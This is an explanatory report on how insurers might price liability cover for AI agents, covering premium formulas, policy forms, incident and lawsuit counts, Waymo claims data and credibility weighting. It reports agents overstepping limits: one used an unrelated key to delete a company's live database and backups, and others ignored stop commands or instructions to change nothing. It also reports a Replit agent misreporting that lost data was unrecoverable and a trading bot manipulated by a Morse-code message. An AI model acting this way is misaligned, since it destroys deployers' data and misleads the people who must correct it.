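# Pricing and insuring harm from AI systems when losses change quickly

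## How liability insurance sets a price, and who needs it for AI

Liability insurance pays for harm that a policyholder does to other people, and usually for the policyholder's legal defence. Motorists, doctors and manufacturers have bought it for generations, and insurers have set its price mostly from past claims. Businesses now want similar cover for AI agents, AI systems that plan and act with little or no human review of each step, for example by sending messages or changing databases. Agents change within months, but a liability claim can take years to settle, so an insurer that waits for claims before setting a price may base it on agents that are no longer in use.

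### Who pays for a deleted database

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when a login credential failed. The agent found a digital key in an unrelated file, used it to reach the company's cloud host, Railway, and deleted the storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. Car rental businesses lost reservations, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) put the disruption at about 30 hours. Railway restored the data from disaster backups within half an hour of reaching the founder, Jer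 Crane.

Several parties share the blame for the deletion. PocketOS's files contained a key with broad permissions, and the agent used it without asking anyone. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, later acknowledged that Railway's programming interface ran the deletion immediately with no way to undo it, although its dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action.

Standard contracts nonetheless leave most of the losses with the deployer, the business that uses the agent. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which govern Cursor unless a customer has negotiated its own agreement, make the user assume all risks of code that runs automatically, including data loss. They cap Anysphere's liability at six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on its models, cap liability at the previous 12 months of fees and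 exclude lost data and lost profits. Anthropic also promises to defend customers against outsiders' claims, but only those about intellectual property. A company in PocketOS's position can recover little from its suppliers under terms like these, and it may owe its own customers much more.

The caps bind only those who agreed to them. A car rental company that never signed Cursor's terms bears its own loss unless someone else pays. It could try suing the developer, meaning the firm that built the agent or the model underneath it, but the outcome is hard to predict with much confidence. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an agent does damage, and noted that developer and user both shape how a model behaves. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier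 (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the court rejected the defense that users can check the answers. But Google had both built and deployed the system, so the ruling gives little guidance on how to divide liability between a developer and a separate deployer.

PocketOS's own losses, which insurers call first-party losses, were the outage and the hours Crane's team spent rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Its liability is whatever it would have to pay the car rental companies if they sued and won. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers, agent developers and model providers all need cover for both. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and so profits if businesses agree, though the co-authors include people from universities, insurers and AI companies.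 Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy with no stake in AIUC, wrote in Tufts Now in 2026 that the largest AI companies were already struggling to buy as much insurance as they wanted.

### From expected losses to a premium

Every premium starts from an estimate of future losses, which is the product of three numbers:

expected losses = exposure × frequency × severity

Exposure is the amount of insured activity, such as miles driven, revenue or agent actions. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure. Severity is the average loss per claim. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard text for actuarial students, gives an example in which 7,500 claims produce $18.75 million of losses, so the severity is $2,500.

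The insurer also has to pay staff, brokers and taxes, and its owners want a return on the capital they put at risk. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) write the whole as an equation: premium equals losses, plus the cost of handling claims, plus underwriting expenses, plus underwriting profit. Some of those expenses, such as commission, are themselves a percentage of the premium, so the insurer has to solve for the premium. *Underwriting Profit Models* (1985) sets out the algebra. If L is expected losses (with claim handling included), E the fixed expenses, t the share of the premium that goes on commission and taxes, and u the share left as profit, then

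P = (L + E) / (1 − t − u)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that run coding agents, and each business's agents take two million actions a year. If the unit of exposure is one million actions, the portfolio has 2,000 units. At a frequency of 0.01 claims per unit, the insurer expects 20 claims a year. At a severity of $100,000 per claim, those claims cost $2 million, or $2,000 per policy. Claim handling adds $250 per policy and fixed expenses add $150, bringing the total to $2,400. Commission and taxes take 20% of the premium and profit takes 5%, so the $2,400 must equal the remaining 75%. The premium is therefore $3,200.

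| Part of the premium | Per policy |
|---|---|
| Expected losses | $2,000 |
| Claim handling | $250 |
| Fixed expenses | $150 |
| Commission and taxes (20%) | $640 |
| Profit (5%) | $160 |
| **Premium** | **$3,200** |

The loss ratio, which is claims and claim-handling costs divided by premiums, comes to about 70%.

The $160 compensates the insurer for holding capital to cover years with more than the average 20 claims. If claims are independent and each costs exactly $100,000, the count will exceed 32 in only about one year in 200. Thirty-two claims cost $3.2 million, so to survive all but those worst years, an insurer needs roughly $1.2 million of capital beyond its expected losses. The profit on 1,000 policies is $160,000, a return of about 13% on that capital. This reasoning works only for a whole portfolio. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* makes the same point about the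 premium equation, since the cost of capital is hard to assign to any single contract.

Suppose the agents change during the year. Businesses adopt a new model and give it wider permissions, and the true frequency turns out to be 0.02. The insurer gets 40 claims and pays $4 million. The extra $2 million uses up its capital, and if it has no other business, it is insolvent. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had held capital to cover bad luck, not a wrong estimate of the frequency. Actuaries call the underlying problem nonstationarity, which means that the loss distribution (how often losses of each size occur) shifts over time, so past losses misstate future ones.

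### Limits, deductibles and reinsurance

Insurers can limit their losses in several ways. A deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. A policy limit is the most the insurer pays. With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, a $300,000 loss costs the insurer $275,000 and a $5 million loss costs it $1 million. The policyholder bears the rest, or the people it harmed do if it cannot pay. Large companies stack policies from several insurers into what brokers call a tower. A tower may include sublimits, which are lower caps for particular kinds of loss. Salangsang (2026), a company co-founder, warns in the opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that a $5 million tower might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

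Insurers also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for their own losses. The invented insurer above might pay a reinsurer to cover the part of its yearly losses between $3 million and $6 million. In the year of 40 claims, the reinsurer would pay $1 million, and the insurer would probably survive. But the reinsurer has to guess the same unknown frequency of claims, and it will charge extra for that uncertainty. The insurer then passes this extra cost on to its customers through their premiums.

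### When the claim arrives

Liability policies come in two forms, and the difference matters a lot when a risk changes quickly. An occurrence policy covers harm done during the policy year, no matter how late the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy year, if the harm happened after a "retroactive date" written into the policy.

Suppose an AI agent makes an error in a client's accounts in 2026, and the client finds it in 2028 and sues in 2029. Under an occurrence policy, the 2026 insurer pays, out of a premium it set about three years before the lawsuit. Under a claims-made policy, the 2029 insurer pays, as long as the policy's retroactive date is before the error. Insurance Journal (2016) explains that insurers introduced the claims-made form to avoid uncertainty about which policies, and how many, would have to cover a loss that emerged slowly.

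The price of a claims-made policy also rises over time. A policy whose retroactive date is its own first day is cheap, because few incidents both occur and lead to a claim within a year. As the policyholder renews, the policy covers more past work. In medical malpractice, the American Academy of Actuaries (2008) estimated that the premium rises for about five to eight years, after which it approaches that of an occurrence policy.

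Claims-made cover appeals to insurers of AI because they can reassess the agents every year and raise the price or withdraw. The policyholder can be left with a gap in cover if the insurer cancels, declines to renew, or moves the retroactive date forward (IRMI, *The Claims-Made CGL Policy*). An extended reporting period, or "tail", lets the policyholder report some later claims. The Hartford's *Claims-Made vs. Occurrence Policy* says that it generally lasts 30 to 60 days, which is too short to help a business whose client sues three years later. The claims-made form therefore makes losses easier for the insurer to forecast partly by leaving the policyholder unsure whether it will have cover when it needs it.

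### Which policy would respond

Most businesses already hold several kinds of liability insurance, and an AI agent's mistake could fall under any of them or none. Insurers usually write general liability on an occurrence basis, and professional, cyber and directors' liability on a claims-made basis.

| Policy line | What it normally pays for | A loss like PocketOS's |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people, damage to their physical property, and some advertising and defamation claims | Probably nothing. The car rental companies lost bookings and records, and policies commonly exclude data from "property". |
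| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Clients' financial losses from mistakes in a service or technology product | The likeliest payer if the car rental companies sued, but no help with PocketOS's own outage. |
| Cyber | The policyholder's own costs after a security failure, such as data recovery and lost income, and claims from people whose data leaked | Doubtful where the wording requires an intruder. |
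| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that managers ran the company badly, often from shareholders | Relevant only if investors sued the management. |

Cyber insurance may not cover a database deleted by an AI agent. Salangsang points out that its wording assumes someone gained unauthorized access, and the agent at PocketOS used a valid key. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and a business with that extra clause might well collect. Two companies with the same loss could therefore get different answers, depending on whether their policies include it.

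None of these lines of insurance was designed for agents, and many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent coverage. Wolff writes in Tufts Now that existing cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent coverage. Insurers carry that risk without having charged for it, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies in response.

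### What makes a risk insurable

Before they take on a new kind of risk, insurers generally want many similar policyholders whose losses are mostly independent, so that the total each year stays near its average. They also need a way to estimate those losses. The worst possible loss must be limited to an amount their capital can cover, and buyers must be willing to pay the resulting price.

There are easily enough AI agents to insure, since a great many businesses run them, but they are much less alike than they look. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that both offer financial advice, one with output filters and human oversight and the other without. An insurer that cannot tell them apart risks adverse selection, in which riskier buyers take cover at a price that safer buyers decline. In the earlier example with a $3,200 premium, if half the businesses have expected losses of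 $1,000 and half $3,000, and claim-handling costs are proportional to those losses, accurate premiums would be $1,700 and $4,700. The safer businesses see that they are paying nearly double and drop out, and the insurer has to raise its price toward $4,700 for those who remain.

Insurance may also make policyholders less careful because someone else pays for their losses, a tendency called moral hazard. For example, a business with full cover has less reason to search its files for stray access keys. Insurers use deductibles partly to counter this, since the business then pays part of the loss itself.

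A more serious difficulty is that claims may not be independent. The capital in the worked example was enough only because a claim by one business did not make a claim by another more likely. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders at once. This is accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at the same time. It also makes an insurer's total losses harder to cap, because a policy limit restricts the size of each claim but not the number of claims.

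Insurers need to estimate expected losses, and this is probably the condition that agents make hardest to meet. On figures that Trout and colleagues cite, the length of task that an agent can finish unaided is doubling about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Longer tasks need not mean proportionately larger losses, and agents may become more reliable as they become more capable, but last year's claims came from businesses using agents for much smaller jobs. This uncertainty affects the price. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues also cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover of generative AI. An increase of around that size might not be enough if expected losses can double within a year.

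Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer individual companies billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry works together on data, testing and standards. Wolff thinks it is not yet clear which AI risks insurers will accept and which they will judge too large or unpredictable. When agents change within months and claims take years, can insurers price the harm and, if so, how and up to what size of loss? Would a business that bought cover take more or less care with its agents?

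## What the record of AI losses shows so far

The public record of AI losses contains little information on frequency, severity or exposure. It consists mostly of lawsuit counts and of incident lists that researchers and volunteers compile from the news. Neither was designed for pricing insurance, and the businesses that would buy the cover rarely appear in either.

### Counting incidents

Most studies start from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalog whose editors write up cases from press reports and volunteers' submissions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains that another catalog, the AIAAIC, also selects its cases directly, while the OECD's monitor groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards. An "incident" in the AIID can be a single event or an episode that lasted years, including any lawsuits that followed.

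Counts of AI incidents vary by source. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that a group at MIT counted 179, 307 and 453 in the same years. MIT's totals are 20% to 32% higher, but both counts grew by a factor of about 2.5 in two years. Some of that growth comes from wider use of AI and some from more press attention, but the totals alone don't show how much comes from each.

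The AIID's staff warn against using its entries to estimate how often incidents happen. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. Many concern older events, including an earthquake warning that failed in February 2023. A large group comes from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and went back through the local press. An insurer that treated these entries as a representative sample would wrongly conclude that using AI is unusually dangerous in Kosovo.

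Of those 148 entries, 27 are scams and impersonation and 25 are political influence campaigns. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of these describe criminals using AI as a tool. The rest of the 11 include some incidents relevant to an insurer of AI agents. One agent tried to delete a Meta executive's emails despite commands to stop, and an X user sent a Morse code message that got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 of tokens.

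### Counting lawsuits

Counts of lawsuits over generative AI range from 173 to more than 700. Trout and colleagues started with 411 separate disputes from a George Washington University database. Of these, 217 involved generative or frontier AI, and plaintiffs filed 173 of those between 2023 and 2025. The higher count comes from Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re written with MIT and Testudo. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the report put the US total at more than 700 between 2020 and 2025, with filings up 978% from 2021 to 2025. Testudo has a financial interest in businesses finding that number alarming, because it began selling AI liability insurance in January 2026.

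The best largely independent study is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in September 2026. (Romanosky also co-wrote the AIUC report.) Hinton (2026) reports the study's main counts in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 generative AI incidents in the AIID, 599 (84%) were misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits, 150 (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models improperly.

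The incidents and the lawsuits are mostly about different things. People who make deepfakes are often anonymous and seldom worth suing, whereas a developer that copied millions of books is easy to identify and has money. Gallagher Re's cases are also quite different from RAND's. Patent and copyright claims together make up only 23% of Gallagher Re's cases, so an insurer could expect very different claims depending on which report it read.

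An agent policy would mostly cover mistakes by AI systems, and these are harder to find in court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared AIID incidents with US federal court opinions. The category for safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems held 261 incidents, about 26% of the total, and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Businesses may still pay for such failures by refunding a customer or settling before a judge writes an opinion, and many disputes never reach a federal court.

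### Why dollar losses and deployers are scarce

The databases record incidents, but news stories seldom report the eventual cost. Companies have little reason to publish it, and even the insurer that pays may not label the claim as AI. Allianz Commercial found that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss in insurers' claims data. It argues that most AI losses fall under cyber, directors' and officers', or product liability. Hinton reports that Allianz is following AI claims worth millions of euros and is building a system to tag claims by cause, and that the head of its AI claims center thinks confirmed losses are the "tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells this cover, but it also sees claims that outsiders do not.

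Fraud is the main exception, because victims tell the police how much they lost. The FBI put the cost of AI-related cybercrime to Americans at $893 million in 2025, most of it from investment fraud. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, or roughly $144,000 each. The total depends heavily on what counts as an AI loss. The same paper reports that cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, cost victims $7.28 billion in 2025. Counting all of those as AI losses would give a figure more than eleven times the $632 million.

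None of these fraud losses were liability for an AI agent's mistake. An insurer can learn something about crime cover from them, but they are little help in estimating what a business would owe if its AI booking agent deleted a client's records.

Deployers are scarce in the record partly for the same reasons. A firm whose agent makes an expensive error inside its own systems can often fix the damage and say nothing. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers barely appear in the RAND data. Identifying a deployer also takes some judgment. The AIID listed both Meta and the hackers who had exploited one of its systems as deployers of that system. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the two coders disagreed more often about who had deployed a system than about who had provided it. Their kappa scores, on which 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.66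 to 0.84 for deployers and 0.86 to 0.92 for providers.

Among those who deploy AI, lawyers make the mistakes that are easiest to see, because judges and opponents read their documents. The AIID's summer batch includes several cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers over invented citations, as well as errors in a bankruptcy motion from the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Underwriters of legal malpractice cover have also begun to report AI claims, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026). Other professions may be making similar mistakes in work that nobody checks.

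### Incidents per unit of use

If incidents rise by 150% while people use AI twenty times as much, each use has become safer. Road safety researchers account for changes in use by dividing deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to calculate a similar rate for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) from public data for 2023 to 2025. They scaled each data series to equal 1 in 2023, averaged the incident series into one index and the usage series into another, and divided the incident index by the usage index.

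| Index | Series | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID reports involving generative or frontier AI | Press attention pushes it up; silence from companies pushes it down |
| Incidents | OpenAI's notices and content removals under EU law, and its child-safety reports | Rises when the company gets better at detecting abuse |
| Incidents | Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | No figures for bans in 2023, and part of 2024 is an estimate |
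| Incidents | Lawsuits over frontier AI | Depends on lawyers' interest as well as on harm |
| Use | Gemini's monthly users and ChatGPT's weekly users (two series) | Mostly consumers; ignores how much each person does |
| Use | Daily messages to ChatGPT | No 2023 figure |
| Use | Tokens (pieces of text) that models process | Models that "reason" at length use many more tokens |
| Use | Business spending on access to models, counted twice | Leaves out models that companies run in-house |

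Trout and colleagues counted business spending twice because the other usage series mostly cover consumers. They also left out a mass removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024, which would have made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. Incidents had therefore grown by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%. Each year the ratio between them was multiplied by about

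2 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.44

and after two years it was at 19.6% of its 2023 level, a fall of about 80%.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn to check whether one unusual series explained the fall. The ratio still fell every time, to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. They then removed series two at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of those 36 versions, or 44 of 45 overall. It did not fall when they dropped both the AIID and the lawsuits. That left only the companies' own disclosures, which have so many gaps in 2023 that the incident index rose to 145.8.

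These tests show that the result does not depend on one or two choices of data. They cannot detect an error that most of the series share, and the most obvious possibility is underreporting. If businesses now disclose a smaller fraction of their AI failures than they did in 2023, incidents per use will appear to fall even if the true rate has not changed. To produce the whole 80% drop, that fraction would have to have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level in two years. That seems like a large decline, but a smaller one could account for part of the drop.

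A less encouraging supplementary comparison in the report divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, so both figures come from the same provider. From 2024 to 2025, the actions grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%. Better detection probably inflated the number of actions, and a single year is limited evidence. But this ratio is the closest the report comes to a like-for-like rate, and it fell far more slowly than the main index.

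Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual figures cannot establish a statistical trend. They also acknowledge that the incident index adds together lawsuits, banned accounts and actual harm, and gives near misses the same weight as disasters. They conclude only that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. Incidents have also fallen as a share of all AI news in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which offers some loose support, but the volume of AI news is an even rougher measure of use.

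If the index is right, exposure in the previous section's formula has risen about 19-fold, and frequency per unit of use has fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level. If severity stayed constant, an insurer that charged for each unit of use would see its expected losses per unit fall by about 80%, while total losses across the economy would be almost four times as high. But the index doesn't measure severity, and if the average loss had become five times as expensive, expected losses per unit of use would not have fallen at all.

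### Are the largest losses growing?

Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are getting worse. PPC Land recounts that Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares in 2022, and that a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages. The tribunal awarded about 812 Canadian dollars in February 2024.

Later cases involve larger stakes. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI search summary had wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the installer. Wolf River sought at least $110 million, but that is its own estimate of its damages, so it is weak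 evidence of what such an error costs.

Families have also sued over deaths. Trout and colleagues cite a lawyers' website that had counted eight wrongful-death suits against OpenAI by May 2026, and a suit against Google by the family of a man who killed himself after using its Gemini chatbot. Governments followed in the autumn. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it could have used ChatGPT logs to warn police before a mass shooting (Seal, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI Alleging Failure to Warn Before Mass Shooting*). Eight US states sued the company in October over alleged harm to children (Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*). Later that month Texas also sued, accusing the company of deceiving and harming Texans (Klibanoff, 2026, *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). These are allegations, but an insurer may have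 to pay for a defence even if the policyholder wins.

The largest sum anyone has agreed to pay is $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to in September 2025 to settle a copyright suit. Tufts Now calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. According to S&P Global, authors had accused the company of pirating half a million books to train its chatbot, so the settlement comes to about $3,000 a book. The loss came from how Anthropic acquired its data, not from a model malfunction, and better testing of the model would not have prevented it.

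In date order, the losses in these cases run from hundreds of dollars to more than a billion. A trend line through them would be misleading because a fare dispute and a copyright class action are different risks. Also, if the number of incidents nearly quadruples, the largest will probably be larger, even if the chance that any given incident is severe has not changed. Gallagher, an insurance broker, found that incidents with direct losses above $1 million have increased steadily since November 2022, but an increase in incidents of every size would produce the same result.

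The cases establish that AI can lead to very large liabilities for developers, but the evidence for deployers is much weaker. The documented failures of agents at work, such as those at Replit and PocketOS, caused disruption and embarrassment, but the owners got their data back. Allianz expects bigger cases. Hinton reports that Allianz thinks one lawsuit over a truck crash, in which the victim blames a driver-assistance system, could cost the industry about $100 million. Allianz gives a similar figure for a suit over "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating a company's use of AI to investors. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the first eight months of 2026, up from 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023.

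### Longer tasks are not the same as larger losses

People who expect losses to grow often point to how quickly AI agents are improving. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human specialists on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt them. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means they slightly more than tripled each year. The four-month doubling time that Trout and colleagues cite comes from METR's page as of April 2026.

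The time horizon measures capability. It doesn't measure how often businesses use agents or what access they give them, and it counts a failed attempt the same whether the agent stopped harmlessly or would have destroyed something valuable. Short tasks can also do great damage, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which would have taken a person a few seconds. A longer time horizon can reduce losses, because an agent that can complete an eight-hour task half the time has usually become more reliable at ten-minute ones.

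Still, capability matters to an insurer because businesses respond to it by giving AI systems bigger jobs with wider permissions and fewer checks. Trout and colleagues also cite research in which agents' consistency and predictability improved more slowly than their capability. If businesses extend their trust as fast as capability improves, losses could rise even while every benchmark score improves. Nobody has the claims data to show whether this is happening.

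### Claims per mile at Waymo

Good claims data exists for one kind of AI, self-driving taxis. Waymo, which runs such taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. A liability claim arises when someone seeks compensation from the party they hold responsible, so claims are a better indication of fault than a count of crashes.

The first study, in 2023, covered 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Swiss Re adjusted its data on private cars to match Waymo's mileage and the postal codes where it drove. The human benchmark was 3.26 property damage claims and 1.11 bodily injury claims per million miles, while Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

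Zero injuries in 3.8 million miles is limited evidence of safety, since human drivers would have produced only about four injury claims over that distance. The second study, in December 2024, extended the record to 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human benchmark drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
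|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Part of the difference might come from Waymo's cars being new, so the study also compared them with recent human-driven models, which have features such as automatic braking. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

Two injury claims are a small number, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. If Waymo's true average over that distance were seven, it would see two or fewer about 3% of the time. But seven would still be 73% below the human figure, so the finding that Waymo generates fewer claims looks solid. Both injury claims were open when the study came out, and the study compared how often claims arose, not their final cost. Waymo also had an obvious interest in the result. Its later safety research covers more driving, including 56.7 million miles in a 2025 paper, but counts crashes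 instead of liability claims.

The AIID gives quite a different impression of Waymo. Atherton lists at least six Waymo incidents among the entries from summer 2026, including a car that drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and one that obstructed an ambulance in Austin. An underwriter should ask whether Waymo has fixed the causes. But the list has no denominator, so nobody could tell from it that Waymo's claims rate was lower than that of human drivers.

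Waymo's record was possible because its cars do one job, and the miles they drive are much like those human drivers were already insured for. The company owns the fleet and logs the distance, so it knows the exposure almost exactly. It also controls the software, the maintenance and where the cars may go. When it changes any of these, it can separate the miles driven before the change from those driven after.

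Thousands of separate businesses choose what their office AI agents do and which systems they can reach, while other companies update the underlying models. There is no agreed unit for measuring agent use, as miles driven are for cars, so researchers have had to improvise. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, estimated the use of deepfake software from the stars that people had given eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Agent actions would be a better unit, and model providers could count them, but actions vary widely in risk, from reading a calendar to deleting a database. Human error is also a poor benchmark, since few firms record how often employees make mistakes such as deleting the wrong file.

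## Updating a price from past claims when the risk keeps changing

An insurer with a usable measure of exposure for AI agents and a few years of claims still has to decide how far to rely on those claims when setting a price. A bad year might mean that a customer's agents are unusually dangerous, or only that the customer was unlucky. Actuaries handle this with credibility, a weight from 0 to 1 that they give to observed claims. The rest of the weight goes to a prior estimate, such as the average for similar businesses.

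### Weighting claims when the risk is stable

In the earlier worked example, expected losses of $2,000 on two million agent actions came to $10 per 10,000 actions. Suppose that is the average for all of an insurer's customers, and one large customer has been losing $15. The insurer's new estimate for that customer is

new estimate = Z × the customer's own average + (1 − Z) × the average for all customers

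The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the best value of Z, the credibility, in a short note at the end of a conference report (Bühlmann, 1965, *Experience Rating and Credibility*). It depends on two variances. Let v be the variance of a customer's yearly losses around its own true rate, which is luck, and let a be the variance of the true rates from one customer to another. After n years, luck leaves a variance of v/n in the customer's own average. The average for all customers misses this customer's true rate with variance a. The expected squared error of the new estimate is therefore

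Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × a

which is smallest when Z = a / (a + v/n). Multiplying top and bottom by n/a gives

Z = n / (n + k), where k = v/a

*A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities* defines k as the expected process variance, v, divided by the variance of the hypothetical means, a. This is the number of years of claims a customer needs before its own record counts for half of its price. If v is 4 and a is 1, then k is 4. After one year at $15, the customer's credibility is 0.2 and the estimate rises from $10 to $11. After four years at $15 the estimate is $12.50, and after 16 it is $14.

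All 16 years count equally in that last figure because the formula assumes the customer's true rate never changes. Bühlmann acknowledged this assumption and praised a colleague, Fritz Bichsel, for tackling risks that change over time, a problem he thought highly important in both theory and practice.

### When the true rate drifts

*An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters* (Mahler, 1990) shows how using older data can make predictions worse when risk changes. It treats baseball teams as policyholders and their defeats as claims, because baseball has 60 years of complete records for the same 16 teams, which no insurer could match. The correlation between a team's results was about 0.64 for consecutive seasons but only about 0.1 for seasons ten years apart. Predicting a team's losing percentage from its last season alone, with the best weight, gave a typical error of 7.2 percentage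 points. Averaging the last ten seasons equally raised the error to 8.4 points. Giving each of the ten seasons its best possible weight lowered it to 6.9 points, only slightly better than using the last season alone.

In a simple model, the right weight for past claims depends on how quickly the risk changes. Suppose the true loss rate for an insurer's whole portfolio moves up or down each year by a random step with variance q. The insurer observes only claims, which scatter around the true rate with variance v.

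Let M be the variance of the insurer's error about this year's true rate before any of this year's claims arrive. The claims provide a second estimate, with variance v. Balancing the two as before gives the new claims a weight of

K = M / (M + v)

The update cuts the error variance to (1 − K) × M, which equals Mv / (M + v). Then the true rate takes another step, which adds q. After enough years the two effects cancel, so that

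M = Mv / (M + v) + q

This simplifies to M² − qM − qv = 0, and the positive solution is

M = (q + √(q² + 4qv)) / 2

The previous estimate has a weight of 1 − K, so each older year of claims counts 1 − K times as much as the year after it. If the newest year has an age of zero, the average age of the data is (1 − K)/K years.

In the table, v is 4, roughly the variance that chance alone would cause in the observed rate of a portfolio with 25 equal-sized claims a year and a true rate near $10.

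| Typical yearly change in the true rate | q | M | Weight on newest year (K) | Average age of data | Typical error in next year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 20 years | $0.45 |
| $1 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.39 | 1.6 years | $1.60 |
| $5 | 25 | 28.5 | 0.88 | 0.1 years | $5.34 |

An insurer can average out luck over decades of claims if the risk drifts slowly, but fast drift makes old claims nearly useness and forces it to rely on the few new ones. A high weight on the newest year therefore means that the insurer has little useful data. In the last row, the insurer puts 88% of the weight on one year of claims, and its typical error is still more than half of the $10 rate.

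The problem is even worse for small insurers. An insurer with a tenth of the customers would have v = 40. At q = 1, the best weight on the newest year then falls to 0.15, and the average age of the data rises to almost six years. Few insurers have six-year-old claims from AI agents, and any such claims would come from products very different from today's.

Statisticians call this updating rule a Kalman filter, and actuaries have known about it for decades. Taylor (2018) built a more elaborate version for groups within groups of policyholders, because models with fixed parameters were tracking changing risks poorly. The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows q. Boor, in *The Credibility of the Overall Rate Indication*, simulated 15 years of losses with a known amount of drift and noise, then estimated both from the simulated record. The estimates implied a weight of 48% on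 the newest year, when the correct weight was 35%. Fifteen years of data were too few to tell whether an unusual year came from a real change or bad luck, and an insurer of AI agents has perhaps three years of data.

A modest mistake in the weight does little harm. In Boor's example, using 48% instead of 35% would raise the error variance by only about 7%. But if an insurer uses the 5% weight from the first row of the table when the true rate is drifting as in the second, its error variance settles at about 10.6 instead of 2.6. Insurers that treat AI agents like an established line of business risk making this much larger mistake.

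### Late claims and fast growth

The model so far assumes that the insurer knows all of last year's claims when it sets this year's price, but liability insurers rarely do. During each extra year of delay, the true rate takes another step that the insurer cannot see, which adds q to the error variance. With q = 1, the error variance is about 2.6 if the insurer's newest data is one year old and about 4.6 if it is three years old.

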